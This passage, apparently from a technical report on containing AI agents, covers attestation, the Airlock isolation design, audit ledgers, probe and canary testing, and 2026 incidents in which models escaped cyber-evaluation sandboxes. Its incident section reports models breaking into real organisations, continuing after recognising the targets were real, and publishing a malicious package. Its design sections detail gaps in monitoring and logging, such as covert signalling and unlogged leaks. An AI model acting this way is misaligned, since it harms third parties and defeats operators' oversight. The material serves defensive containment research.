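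3. The virtual machine passes the challenge to the RMM, which returns a signed token containing the challenge and the measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, and compares the initial measurement with the value it expects.
5. If everything matches, the verifier sends the password.

Without the challenge, a dishonest host could save a token from an honest virtual machine and present it months later for a different one.

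To get the expected value, somebody usually inspects the source code, builds the same image and computes its hash. The hash identifies the software but gives no information about its quality. Forough and colleagues note that a model poisoned during training, or a program with a backdoor, will attest correctly and then run as its attacker intended.

The initial measurement also omits software that arrives after the check. In *AgenTEE*, each confidential VM starts from a public image and proves its identity to the company that owns it. The company then sends its model weights, prompts or agent code through an encrypted connection, which keeps them secret from the device's owner. But the initial measurement identifies only the public image, so an outsider would need further evidence to know which agent ran inside.

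### Two virtual machines instead of one

Putting the agent and the mediator in one confidential VM protects both from the host but leaves the mediator exposed to the agent, which may take over the kernel they share. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore put them in separate confidential VMs. One holds the agent, its tools and any subagents. The other, the Airlock VM, holds the mediator, the credentials and the log.

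A virtual machine normally gets its disk and network from the host, through virtual devices that exchange data with it in shared memory. Airlock instead serves these devices from the Airlock VM, using 32 MB of memory that only the Airlock VM and the agent's VM can access. The agent's VM has a socket for connecting to programs in the Airlock VM and a file system that the Airlock VM stores and controls, but no network card or disk of its own.

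The firmware sets this up before the agent starts. Each virtual machine gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other by its initial measurement. The RMM checks that the policies agree and the measurements are correct, maps the shared memory only into those two machines, and removes any memory that the agent's VM shares with the host. Nobody can change the policy afterwards. Even an agent with complete control of its own kernel can't add another device. This design is about as close to the definition of a sealed runtime as any published design for agents, but an agent that colludes with the host could still signal to it covertly.

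Airlock builds on OpenShell, an agent runtime from Nvidia. When the agent opens a network connection, a small program called the broker, running beside it, intercepts the call and forwards it to OpenShell's supervisor in the Airlock VM. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the user's policy, opens its own connection to the outside and relays the data. As in Claude Code, the agent has only placeholder credentials, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests. An agent that takes over the broker can make up requests, but the supervisor still checks them against the policy.

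This arrangement also limits the damage if the seal fails, because an agent that reaches the internet without going through the Airlock VM still doesn't have the user's passwords. Abdollahi and colleagues mention that a real credential could still get back to the agent if a website repeats part of the request in its reply.

Files go through a similar check. The agent's entire file system, including the files its operating system starts from, comes from the Airlock VM, so the policy applies to every process in the agent's VM. Boot rules set the outer limits, and the user's policy can only narrow them. One weakness is that the Airlock VM relies on the kernel of the agent's VM to identify the user making each request. An agent that controls that kernel can misreport the user, and could presumably get whatever the rules allow to any user in that VM, but no more.

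The trusted computing base includes the whole Airlock VM, with its own Linux kernel, supervisor, policy engines and logging service. All of this has to handle hostile requests correctly, and it is far too much code to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the mediator completely. But with Airlock the agent can reach much less of the trusted code than it could from a container, because it has two devices to attack instead of the host kernel's full range of system calls.

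### The outside ledger

The Airlock VM keeps a log of four kinds of record:

- each policy it loads, with a hash
- each decision about a file request
- each new connection that the agent's sandbox opens, with its destination
- each connection and name lookup that leaves the device

It records every time a process creates, renames or deletes a file, but combines reads and writes into one record per open file.

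Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain from that point on. But an attacker who took over the Airlock VM could recompute the later hashes and produce a consistent chain. The Airlock VM therefore groups its records into windows and sends an entry for each window to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Each entry contains as many of the window's records as fit into 8 KiB, a count of those left out, and a single hash that covers all the window's records. The service returns a signed receipt.

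The log also has to show which software wrote it. The Airlock VM writes to the ledger with a private key. When it boots, it puts a hash of that key's certificate and a boot identifier into its attestation token, which becomes the first record in the chain. A forger could copy the token to the start of a false log, but would then have to write the entries with a different key or name a different boot.

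A new HTTPS connection must wait until the outside ledger confirms its record, because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the device. File accesses, ordinary HTTP requests and name lookups don't wait. The Airlock VM sends file-access records every two seconds by default. If an attacker takes over the Airlock VM, the last few seconds of unconfirmed records may disappear, and everything written afterwards is worthless as evidence. A name lookup can carry a short secret in the name, so those few seconds could be enough to leak a password with no record in the ledger.

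The Airlock VM writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing is happening, so a verifier can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

### Speed, and the prototype behind it

No processor with Arm CCA was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work. They used QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware, to check that Airlock works, and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board that emulates the protected environment in software.

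| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal to the other VM and back | 38.5 µs, passing through the host | 9.9 µs |
| 64-byte message and reply | 35.3 µs, within one VM | 30.9 µs |
| 256 KB message and reply | 171.8 µs, within one VM | 374.5 µs |
| Socket throughput | within one VM | 51 to 70% lower |
| Small writes forced to disk one by one | direct disk access | 35% lower throughput |
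| Average agent task | 85.7 s, within one VM | 91.4 s, or 95.0 s with the ledger |

The signals are faster because the firmware delivers them without involving the host. Large transfers slow down the most, but agents spend most of their time waiting for a model. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 benchmark tasks six times in each configuration, and model calls took more than 70% of the total time. The ledger's delay comes almost entirely from HTTPS connections. Each new connection waited about 259 milliseconds for confirmation, and the average task opened 14.6.

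The task times are rough because the agent took different numbers of steps in different runs. Disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% faster under Airlock, which is surely chance. The evaluation also did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

These measurements suggest that the design is fast enough for everyday use. They don't show whether it would withstand an attack, because the board lacks the hardware checks that are supposed to enforce the isolation. The case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of the design and will need testing on real processors.

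### Would Airlock's log show a clean exit?

Suppose the agent that must produce summary.pdf runs under Airlock and reaches the sales database over HTTPS. The ledger would have to show any side effect or live carrier.

| What the run left behind | What the ledger would contain | Enough to detect it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An undeclared file on its disk | A record of its creation | Yes |
| An altered row in the sales database | The time and destination of a connection | No |
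| A valid access token | The policy and past connections | No |
| A job on another server that will send an email tomorrow | The time and destination of a connection | No |

Airlock works well for local files because every change has to pass through the Airlock VM before it reaches the disk. However, the kernel in the agent's VM holds some writes in memory for speed and sends them later. Whoever checks the files at the end of a run has to wait until the kernel has sent these writes or that VM has stopped. Otherwise, the files may change after the check.

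Remote services are harder to account for, because the ledger can show that the agent contacted the database at 10:42 but not whether it read or deleted a row inside the encrypted connection. The supervisor can limit the type of request, so a read-only policy would help if the service doesn't let read requests change data. Abdollahi and colleagues say that Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of authorised remote services, and that it doesn't provide a complete trace of the agent's computations. The file-upload attack on Claude Cowork might well get past Airlock, because the upload would go to an approved destination.

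The placeholder credentials help with carriers because the agent never had the real token and so can't have copied it to another machine. The operator has only one copy to deal with. But that token remains valid until somebody revokes it, and the four kinds of record don't include revocation or the end of a run. If the log stops, a verifier can't tell whether the operator shut everything down properly, the software crashed, or the host terminated it.

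### Leaving an SGX enclave

Two pieces of formal work define what should happen when a program leaves trusted hardware. One concerns SGX enclaves, whose code shares the processor's registers (small storage slots for values in use) with the ordinary program around it. If the enclave returns without clearing them, it may leak part of a secret to that program.

Antonino, Wołoszyn and Roscoe (2021), in *Guardian*, divide an enclave's work into four phases and restrict how it may use outside memory in each.

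| Phase | What the enclave does | Reads outside memory? | Writes to outside memory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Cleans the registers and copies in its inputs | Yes | No |
| Secure | Does its computation | No | No |
| Outside call | Asks the ordinary program for something, such as a file | Yes | Yes |
| Exit | Copies out its results and cleans the registers | No | Yes |

By the end of the exit phase, ten named registers must contain zero, and the two registers that track the program's stack must point back to ordinary memory. An enclave is "orderly" if it meets these conditions and similar ones for entry and for the order of the phases. An enclave that rejects its input during entry goes straight to the exit phase, so it must meet the exit conditions in that case too.

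The Guardian tool checks these rules by running the enclave's code with symbols in place of actual values, so that one pass can cover many possible inputs. It treats anything the enclave reads from outside as a value that an attacker could have chosen. Antonino and colleagues used it on 15 programs. It found no violations in four of Intel's own enclaves, but several others mishandled an empty pointer by skipping the copying of input into the enclave and then using memory that an attacker could control. The maintainers acknowledged and fixed the problems.

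"Clean" here means that the registers and stack pointers leak no information and that the enclave reads no outside memory while exiting. During an outside call, the enclave may have the ordinary program write a file or send a message, and Guardian's exit rules don't require anyone to undo this. The enclave still exists after an exit, and the program can enter it again. Antonino and colleagues say that being orderly doesn't guarantee security or correctness.

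Their tool also leaves out enclave exits forced by hardware exceptions, though attackers have exploited the code that handles these exits. AI-driven processes have a similar problem. If a watchdog kills an agent when its time runs out, the agent never runs its final clean-up code, so a clean exit can't depend on that code.

### Ending a measured session

The other formal treatment concerns the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements in special registers. Software can't write an arbitrary value into one of these registers. It can reset some of them to a fixed default, or it can "extend" one with a value *x*, which replaces the register's contents by

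new value = *H*(old value ‖ *x*),

where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The final value depends on everything added and on the order, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it.

*System M* (Jia, Sen and colleagues, 2015) uses a logic for reasoning about programs to analyse Memoir, an earlier design that protects services such as password managers. To keep a secret key between sessions without letting other software read it, Memoir stores the key in a part of the TPM's memory that software can read only while register 17 contains a particular value *s*. Memoir starts with a "late launch", a processor command that extends register 17 with a program's hash and runs that program in a fresh session with nothing else running.

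Let *p*₀ be the register's value at the start of a late launch, *m* the hash of Memoir's code, and *v* the hash of the service Memoir protects.

| Step | Register 17 | Can software read the key? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The late launch starts Memoir | *p*₁ = *H*(*p*₀ ‖ *m*) | No |
| Memoir adds the service's hash | *s* = *H*(*p*₁ ‖ *v*) | Yes |
| Memoir reads the key, updates its stored record, then adds a dummy value | *H*(*s* ‖ 0) | No |
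| The service runs and the session exits | Anything except *p*₀, *p*₁ or *s* | No |

Register 17 must not contain *p*₁ when Memoir exits, even though *p*₁ doesn't unlock the key. The hash *v* is not secret, so any program that ran with *p*₁ in the register could extend it with *v*, obtain *s* and read the key. Jia and colleagues therefore prove that Memoir never exits with the register holding any value on the way to *s*. It follows that register 17 contains *s* only while a Memoir session is running.

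The difficult part is that an attacker may supply the service, so nobody knows its code in advance. The proof relies on the fact that the service can affect the TPM only by calling the TPM's own functions. Once the register has left the path to *s*, none of these functions can bring it back during the session, so no sequence of calls can either.

The same reasoning applies to a sealed runtime. If every operation that the mediator permits makes no undeclared changes to the outside world, then neither does the whole run, whatever the agent decides to do. An operator could in principle establish that half of a clean exit from the mediator's rules, without inspecting anything afterwards. The other half, the absence of live carriers, is not true when the run starts, because the agent already has a live process and usually a valid token, so somebody has to explicitly end them.

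Memoir adds the dummy value, which cuts off its own access to the key, before it lets the untrusted service run. If the service then misbehaves or the session ends abruptly, the key is already inaccessible. An operator could similarly revoke any access an agent no longer needs before the agent handles untrusted material.

For Memoir, a clean exit means that register 17 no longer unlocks the key. Jia and colleagues separately prove that the key doesn't leak if the original service keeps it secret. Neither result rules out other effects, because Memoir sends its response and an encrypted copy of the service's state outside before it exits, and the service could also have sent messages of its own. The proof covers a mathematical model of Memoir and the TPM, so its guarantee could fail on a real chip with a flaw.

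### Why a good start does not show a good exit

Abdollahi and colleagues warn that attestation doesn't prove that measured software "remains uncompromised". Suppose a confidential VM starts at 10:00 with the expected software, and at 10:20 the agent takes over its kernel. At 11:00 a verifier sends a fresh challenge, and the firmware signs a new token containing the challenge and the initial measurement from 10:00. Every check succeeds, even though the measurement was taken before the takeover.

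Asking for more tokens helps only if they contain newer measurements. Arm CCA has registers for these measurements that software can extend during the run, much like those of a TPM. A virtual machine could extend one each time it loads a program, and the final token would then reflect the whole sequence. An attacker who takes over later can't remove earlier measurements. However, later measurements depend on the software that makes them, so the attacker can stop adding them or add the hash of an innocent program while running a different one.

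It is safer to keep the measuring software out of the process's reach. In Airlock, the RMM records the policy that connects the two virtual machines. Nobody can change that policy while they run, so measuring it is more useful at the exit than measuring a kernel, which can change. A token from 11:00 therefore shows that, for the whole hour, the agent's VM had no approved path for its data except through the Airlock VM.

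The Airlock VM stores all the agent's files, so it could also hash each one at the end of the run without any input from the agent's VM, though the published design doesn't include this step. It couldn't do the same for all of the agent's memory, because the hardware isolates the two VMs and lets the Airlock VM read only the small area they share. For the rest of the memory, the operator would have to show that the agent's VM no longer exists.

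A measurement of the disk can also go out of date. Arm CCA doesn't stop the host from replacing a disk with an older copy, so files that the operator deleted at the exit could come back. Abdollahi and colleagues tried combining Airlock with ShieldFS, an encrypted file system that registers each new state of the disk with an outside service. When someone next opens the disk, ShieldFS compares it with the latest registered state and detects an older copy. Their prototype registers these states on the same Microsoft ledger that it uses for the log.

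## How is a seal tested, and how have seals held up?

A seal may be open during a run even if the operator has written a correct policy, chosen a strong boundary and attested the software that enforces it. One machine may lack a setting that the others have, or an engineer may have switched off a rule for debugging and forgotten about it. *AI Sandboxes* therefore doesn't accept a policy as evidence of containment. A containment claim needs a record that the control was active while the program ran, and the record has to connect the tested configuration to an observed response. For a robot's emergency stop, the record covers the triggering event, the relay's delay and the motor's final state under load. For an agent's network rule, it would cover the attempted connection, the refusal and the time.

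The paper distinguishes a sandbox that lets harm out from one whose records make it look better than it is. Records can mislead even without an attacker, for example when a code comment describes a protection that nobody built.

### Probes, decoys and overload

A denied-connection probe is a small program inside the runtime that tries to open a connection the policy forbids. The connection could also fail because the target server is down or the probe has the wrong address, so a failure alone doesn't show that the seal works. The tester should therefore run the same probe outside the runtime first, where it should succeed, and use a target server that logs every connection it receives. The probe also has to try every route an agent could use. A web request, a name lookup and a request from one of the agent's built-in tools may pass through different software, so a block on one route doesn't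 show that the others are blocked.

Testers use decoy files, often called canaries, to test disk access. To test reading, they put a unique string in a file that the agent may not read, ask the agent for the file, and search its answer and the full transcript for the string. To test deletion, they place a worthless file outside the agent's folder and check afterwards that it is still there and has the same hash. Because they inspect the file itself, the result doesn't depend on what any command reported.

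A resource-exhaustion test tries to use up memory, disk space or the permitted number of processes. The tester checks that the limits hold and that the mediator keeps refusing and recording while the machine is overloaded. The review question for containment in *AI Sandboxes* includes whether anyone tested the boundaries under load.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that a system that checks an agent's commands before they run could lose log records without warning. The log was complete when one program wrote to it at a time, so a test on a quiet machine would have missed the fault. It lost 9.66% of its records with two programs writing at once and 31.32% with eight. Jing fixed this by making each writer lock the file, write the record in one step and force it to disk. Losses fell to zero in every repetition, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

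Jing also deliberately broke parts the system relies on, for example by corrupting the policy file or making the log unwritable, to see whether the system would fall back to refusing requests. It did so in 87.5% of cases. After a software update, the measured figure dropped to 81.2%, although the system had not become worse. The update had stopped one of the faults from taking effect, so the test no longer measured what Jing thought it did.

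A pass before the run covers only the configuration at that moment. Hickey (2026), in *SaltBench*, reports a sandbox whose rules did not cover a working folder created during a run. An operator can catch such changes by repeating the probes while the agent works. Suppose a seal opens for *d* minutes at an unpredictable time, and a probe of the affected route runs every *τ* minutes. If *d* is at least *τ*, a probe will catch the opening. If *d* is shorter, the chance is

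*P*(caught) = *d* / *τ*,

so a probe every ten minutes catches a two-minute opening one time in five. The odds are worse if the agent can predict the probe and wait for it to pass.

Hickey's benchmark, which compares ways of instructing coding agents, first runs five probes for a decoy, network escapes, reads of protected files, writes through a linked folder, and the route to the compiler. The program that launches the agents won't start unless the latest result of every probe is a pass and includes the hash of the current launch script, so passes from before an edit to the script don't count.

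Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside partners to take extra steps before testing a model with reduced cyber safeguards. They should verify the network settings before every evaluation and have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. They should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds, supervise it closely, and ideally run the attempt inside a second sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute also nests its environments in SandboxEscapeBench, an open benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. Each container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still isolated from real systems.

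In its guidance, Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task can be solved. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish. This makes them more likely to leave the intended scope, so containing them depends more on the seal.

### How much evidence is enough?

*AI Sandboxes* grades evidence in words, because numerical grades would look more precise than the evidence usually justifies. Each grade applies to one property, such as containment, and to one stated claim.

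| Grade | What it requires or means |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Documented measurements that others can review; for containment, a tested boundary and a tested way to intervene |
| Moderate | A documented and plausible control, with incomplete tests or records |
| Weak | A partial control, or one that depends on undocumented defaults or ignores the main threat |
| Absent | No such control or record |
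| Unclear | Too little public evidence to decide; counts as Absent when someone wants to rely on it |

A claim usually depends on several properties. If Rel(*D*) is the set of properties that claim *D* can't do without, and *e*(*d*) is the grade for property *d*, the evidence supports the claim at most to the level

ℒ(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), for all *d* in Rel(*D*).

In one of the paper's examples, an agent does well in an environment with imitation websites and tools, where software records every step, and someone then claims that the agent is safe to use with real accounts. Observability and reproducibility are rated Strong, but containment is rated Absent because nobody has tested whether the permission checks would contain the agent's authority over a real account. Support for the whole claim is therefore Absent too, and running ten times as many tasks would not change this. The evidence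 does support the narrower claim that the agent completed the tasks with the authority it had in the test.

The rule sets only an upper limit and doesn't give the probability that a system is safe. Strong grades on every property don't prove that the properties work together. Choosing the properties in Rel(*D*) also involves judgement, though *AI Sandboxes* forbids removing a property for having an inconvenient grade.

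### Ninety-four commands that should have failed

Jing's system uses four separate components to draft an agent's action, allow or refuse it, carry it out if approved, and review the log. An operating-system sandbox confines whatever runs. Of the benchmark's 313 cases, 122 disguise a forbidden action so that a filter looking for familiar text might miss it. Jing took the 94 of these that contain a shell command and that a correct policy should refuse, and ran them against the real sandbox on a Windows 11 machine. The test used a relocated copy of the system so that a successful attack would not destroy the original.

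| Outcome | Commands |
| --- | --- |
| The tool or shell refused, with a genuine denial message | 57 |
| The approval step refused, because nobody was there to approve | 4 |
| The agent itself declined | 5 |
| The command could not run in the test layout | 10 |
| The command ran without effect | 11 |
| Inconclusive | 2 |
| The command ran and took effect | 5 |

The sandbox refused 61 commands and failed to stop 5, so Jing calculates a failure rate of 7.6% (5 of 66). This leaves out the 5 commands that the agent declined and the 10 that couldn't run, because they never tested the sandbox. It also leaves out the commands that had no effect and the inconclusive ones. Counting all of these as successes would make it look as if the sandbox had stopped about 95% of the commands.

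Of the five commands that took effect, three deleted files inside the agent's workspace, where the sandbox allows changes, so the policy was at fault and the boundary held. The fourth result was unclear because the agent had created its own scratch files. The fifth was a real escape, in which an ordinary delete command removed a decoy file outside the workspace, returned exit code 0 and produced no denial message.

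The sandbox blocked writing everywhere outside the workspace, but blocked deletion only on the workspace's disk volume. The decoy was on another volume, so it could be deleted. An exit record made up of exit codes and denial messages would have listed the deletion as a normal, successful command. Jing found the escape because the test checked whether the decoy still existed.

Jing had earlier estimated the sandbox's performance with a simulation, which assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing a file also blocks deleting it. Over 117 disguised commands, the simulation put the rate of successful attacks at 7.7%, almost the same as the measured 7.6%, but the agreement was a coincidence. Among the 94 commands, the simulation predicted that five would take effect, and five entirely different ones did. The totals can therefore match even when the model of the boundary is wrong, so a tester has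 to try each operation separately in each kind of place.

To measure how much the sandbox contributed, Jing ran 88 of the commands again with it switched off and everything else unchanged. Of these, 45 changed from refused to executed, and none changed the other way. If the sandbox made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of all 45 going the same way would be

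2 × (1/2)⁴⁵ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The sandbox accounted for the refusal of about half of the commands and didn't change the result for the other 43.

On this comparison's first attempt without the sandbox, two commands reached the live system by a route that Jing had not excluded and deleted a protected file. A decoy check after each case caught the deletion. Jing restored the file and left out six commands that could still reach the live system, which reduced the number of pairs from 94 to 88.

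Four other errors affected the first attempts to run the commands. Some commands never reached the agent, a script never started, a missing setting produced "path not found" errors, and the test software counted ordinary words in the agent's replies as denials. Each error gave a plausible result that could make a sandbox look stronger than it was. Running the same commands without the seal is a good defence against this, because a command that fails both with and without the seal provides no evidence about the seal.

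The seal also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks in the simulation, after Jing corrected it, because the policy and the sandbox had different lists of permitted folders. Tests should therefore include permitted actions. A runtime that refuses everything will pass every denial test, but people who can't get their work done will look for a way to switch it off. Jing worked alone on one machine with one operating system, so the percentages may not apply to other sandboxes.

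### A documented sandbox that did not exist

Hickey had a strong reason to check the seal. SaltBench gives coding agents a task and scores the result with hidden tests, so a score would mean little if the agent could read those tests or find a reference solution online. One part of the project used a checker for formally verified code, and the checker's documentation described a sandbox around it. When Hickey searched the program for that sandbox, he found only the comment describing it and realized that the checker had been running without one.

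A test covers only the behaviour that its input triggers, as Hickey found when building the missing sandbox. Hickey first established that the checker needed to start four other programs, and allowed only those. A test on an input that contained only proofs passed. A different test then crashed, and the error message revealed that the checker also needed a fifth program. Had Hickey stopped after the first test, its pass would have become the evidence that the new sandbox worked. Documentation is also limited as evidence, because it records what somebody intended to build.

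The other problem was in the agents' own environment. The sandbox stopped commands in the agent's shell from reading certain files, including login details. A probe tried to read these files through the shell and through another program started inside the sandbox, and the sandbox blocked both attempts. But the agent also had a built-in tool for reading files, which ran outside the sandbox in the software that controlled the agent. No rule limited the paths this tool could read. The probe could not detect this gap because it ran inside the sandbox.

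Hickey then checked whether agents had used this gap. In 278 recorded runs from one part of the project, no agent had pointed the file tool at a protected path. Hickey had first confirmed that the search would find such a read by testing it on one example that should count and two that should not. The result is good news about those agents, but as Hickey writes, "an absence of exploitation is not a presence of protection", so a clean transcript does not show that a seal held.

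The repair uses a single list of protected paths to generate both the sandbox's rules and the rules for the agent's tools. Hickey tested it with a decoy file, whose text appeared in the agent's final message when the tool rules were off. With the rules on, the agent reported that it couldn't read the file, and the text appeared nowhere in the transcript. A probe should go through the same tools as the agent, and testers should check that the probe fails when the protection is missing.

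Hickey configured a sandbox for 124 other runs but had no probe that exercised its operating-system layer until after they had finished, so no one will ever know whether that layer contained them. On the scale in *AI Sandboxes*, containment by that layer would be Unclear for these runs, which counts as Absent for anyone who wants to rely on it.

SaltBench also had to correct its abstract, which had described the agents as cut off from the network. This was true only of the runs with Claude. In five runs with Google's Gemini, the client program gave the agent web search results. Hickey disclosed these runs and removed them from all comparisons.

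### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two AI developers learned that their models had escaped test environments that were supposed to have no internet access and entered other organisations' systems. Both developers were measuring how well the models could attack computers, and had removed the safeguards that normally block such attacks. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) describes OpenAI's test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model attempted ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn security flaws into working attacks. The models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the other case.

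| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When the runs acted | July 11 to 13 | From April |
| When the developer learned of it | July 20 | July 23 to 24 |
| When the public learned of it | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | July 30 |
| How it was found | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, and OpenAI later concluded that its own agents were probably responsible | Anthropic reviewed stored transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure |
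| Stated cause | The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability | A misconfiguration left internet access open |

Two other cases took longer to surface than the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI run involving the Australian Medicare portal took place on June 18, and OpenAI learned of it in August. An incident involving Google's Gemini occurred in May and was confirmed in September.

Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. All six runs took place in, or interacted with, environments run by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither knew about the open connection until the review.

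In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7's target was a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. When Claude couldn't reach the simulated target, it found the real company and broke in, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, Claude eventually recognised that the system was real but continued anyway.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Claude used the credentials it obtained there to get further into that company's systems. The package was a carrier in the sense used here, because it acted for the run on machines the run had never contacted. Even a complete inspection of the test environment would have missed its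 effects on those machines.

In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

The delays were long even though Anthropic had stored the transcripts. Once it started looking, it found suspicious ones on the first day and had identified all three incidents by the next. By then, the earliest runs were between 85 and 114 days old. Anthropic explains that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When it published its findings, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

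OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents, and by then Hugging Face had already made it public. Throughout that week, an exit record claiming no side effects would have been wrong. Neither company's discovery began with an alarm from the seal.

The two causes need different tests. A denied-connection probe on the affected machines would probably have found Anthropic's open connection before the first run, since using the connection took no special skill. OpenAI's environment would have passed the same probe, because the ordinary routes were closed and the models got out through an unknown flaw. Finding such a flaw in advance requires an attacker about as skilled as the model, which is a good reason to let the model try first under supervision.

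A third incident had a different cause. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, researchers had deliberately switched on network access, the model did not escape its sandbox, and the institute found no resulting harm. No test of the seal would have failed, because the network access was intentional and the problem was how far it reached.

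Anthropic also suspects that training contributes to such behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments, each of which had rewarded cheating or could do so. That model tended to break out of simulated sandboxes and attack simulated systems. Anthropic's production models did not do so to the same degree.

### Misconfigured seals, or seals too easy to misconfigure?

In its first account, Anthropic treated its incidents mainly as an operational mistake. Its models used a connection somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's models had to exploit a new vulnerability. By this account, the seals failed because people set them up badly, and better checks would fix the problem. Anthropic later reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its own sandbox tooling to reach a forbidden outside system. By the end of August,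 however, Anthropic had added to its explanation that the models had reasoned their way past signs that the internet was real and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

The other reading puts less weight on who made which mistake and more on how hard a seal is to configure correctly. If experienced teams repeatedly believe that an open environment is closed, that difficulty is itself a weakness of the seal. SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026) describes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as the same category of failure, found by two leading laboratories within about a week. Schneier's essay has a blunter subtitle, which calls attempts at control futile and urges a turn to defence.

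A good deal of the evidence supports this second view. The internal review that found no broken boundary also found various misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Hickey was looking for gaps and still approved a probe that could not detect one. Jing's simulation was wrong about how the sandbox handled deletion.

Scale makes such mistakes more costly. If each run has a probability *p* of finding and using an opening, the probability that at least one of *n* runs does so is

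1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each run has a one in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 141,006 independent runs is about 76%. That failure rate is only illustrative, and runs that share a configuration will tend to fail together. But a fault that looks negligible in a single run may be almost certain to matter over a whole testing programme.

Anthropic's figures don't show how often seals are misconfigured. They count only the runs in which a model broke into a real organisation, which were six out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In many other runs, the environment may have had an open connection that the model never used, as with the agents in Hickey's 278 transcripts. A fair estimate of the misconfiguration rate would need probe results from many environments, including those where nothing went wrong.

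"Futile" still seems too strong. Jing's sandbox stopped 45 commands that got through when it was switched off, and an ordinary connection test would probably have prevented the break-ins that began in April. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that nobody should rely on a single seal or an untested one. Before July, Irregular's environment might well have received a Moderate grade for containment because its isolation was documented and plausible, but that grade would have been wrong for months.

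Anthropic similarly says that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. It has since moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

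Another new layer is the prompt. Anthropic now asks partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as telling the model not to access the internet, rather than as claims such as "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false. The new phrasing removes a source of confusion, but the prompt is probably the weakest layer. Jing told three leading models to seek approval before any dangerous action, then asked them to judge disguised commands. The models let through 94.7% of the commands, counting requests for approval as permission because an agent working alone may end up approving its own requests. A model often gave different answers when it judged the same case five times.

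## How is it shown that nothing is left on the machine?

A run can leave things on the machine even if the seal holds throughout. A background process may still be running, an edited file may affect the next program that reads it, and a password may remain in memory. Each kind of leftover needs its own check. The operator can make most of these checks from outside the runtime, without relying on the agent or any program it started.

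### Ending every process

When a Linux process ends, its children usually keep running. The kernel gives each orphan a new parent, often process number 1. An operator who kills only the agent's main process may therefore leave a web server or a half-finished download running, with no obvious connection to the agent.

Process groups let an operator signal several processes at once. A terminal uses them to stop a chain of commands when the user presses Ctrl-C. But a process can leave its group by starting a new session, as many ordinary programs do when they move into the background. Su and Wen's watchdog may have had this weakness.

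A PID namespace numbers its processes separately, starting from 1. When process 1 ends, the kernel kills all the others in the namespace. A process can't leave the PID namespace it started in, so it can't escape by opening a new session.

Control groups mainly limit memory and processor time, but they can also be used to end a run. Every new process starts in its parent's control group. On recent kernels, writing "1" to the file cgroup.kill kills every process in the group and in any groups below it, including processes that start during the kill. Another file, cgroup.events, contains "populated 1" while any of these processes is alive and "populated 0" when none is. A monitor outside the runtime can watch this file and record when the group became empty.

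That time is better evidence than the time of the kill command, because a process waiting for a faulty disk may not die until the kernel finishes the disk operation, which could take minutes. Looking for the old process numbers is also unreliable, because the kernel reuses them. The agent must not be able to write to the control-group files, or it could move a process into a different group before the kill.

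An empty control group is evidence only about processes that started inside it. If the agent can reach the Docker service or the system's task scheduler, it can have that service start a program, which will belong to the service's group. The operator therefore has to show that the seal blocked access to these services, or check them too.

### A supervised runtime for supercomputers

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a system in which several of these problems occurred. Metere ran the tests and works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system. The system runs AI agents and their simulations on supercomputers, where one job consists of many cooperating processes called ranks. A supervisor program starts each rank and can pause or kill it.

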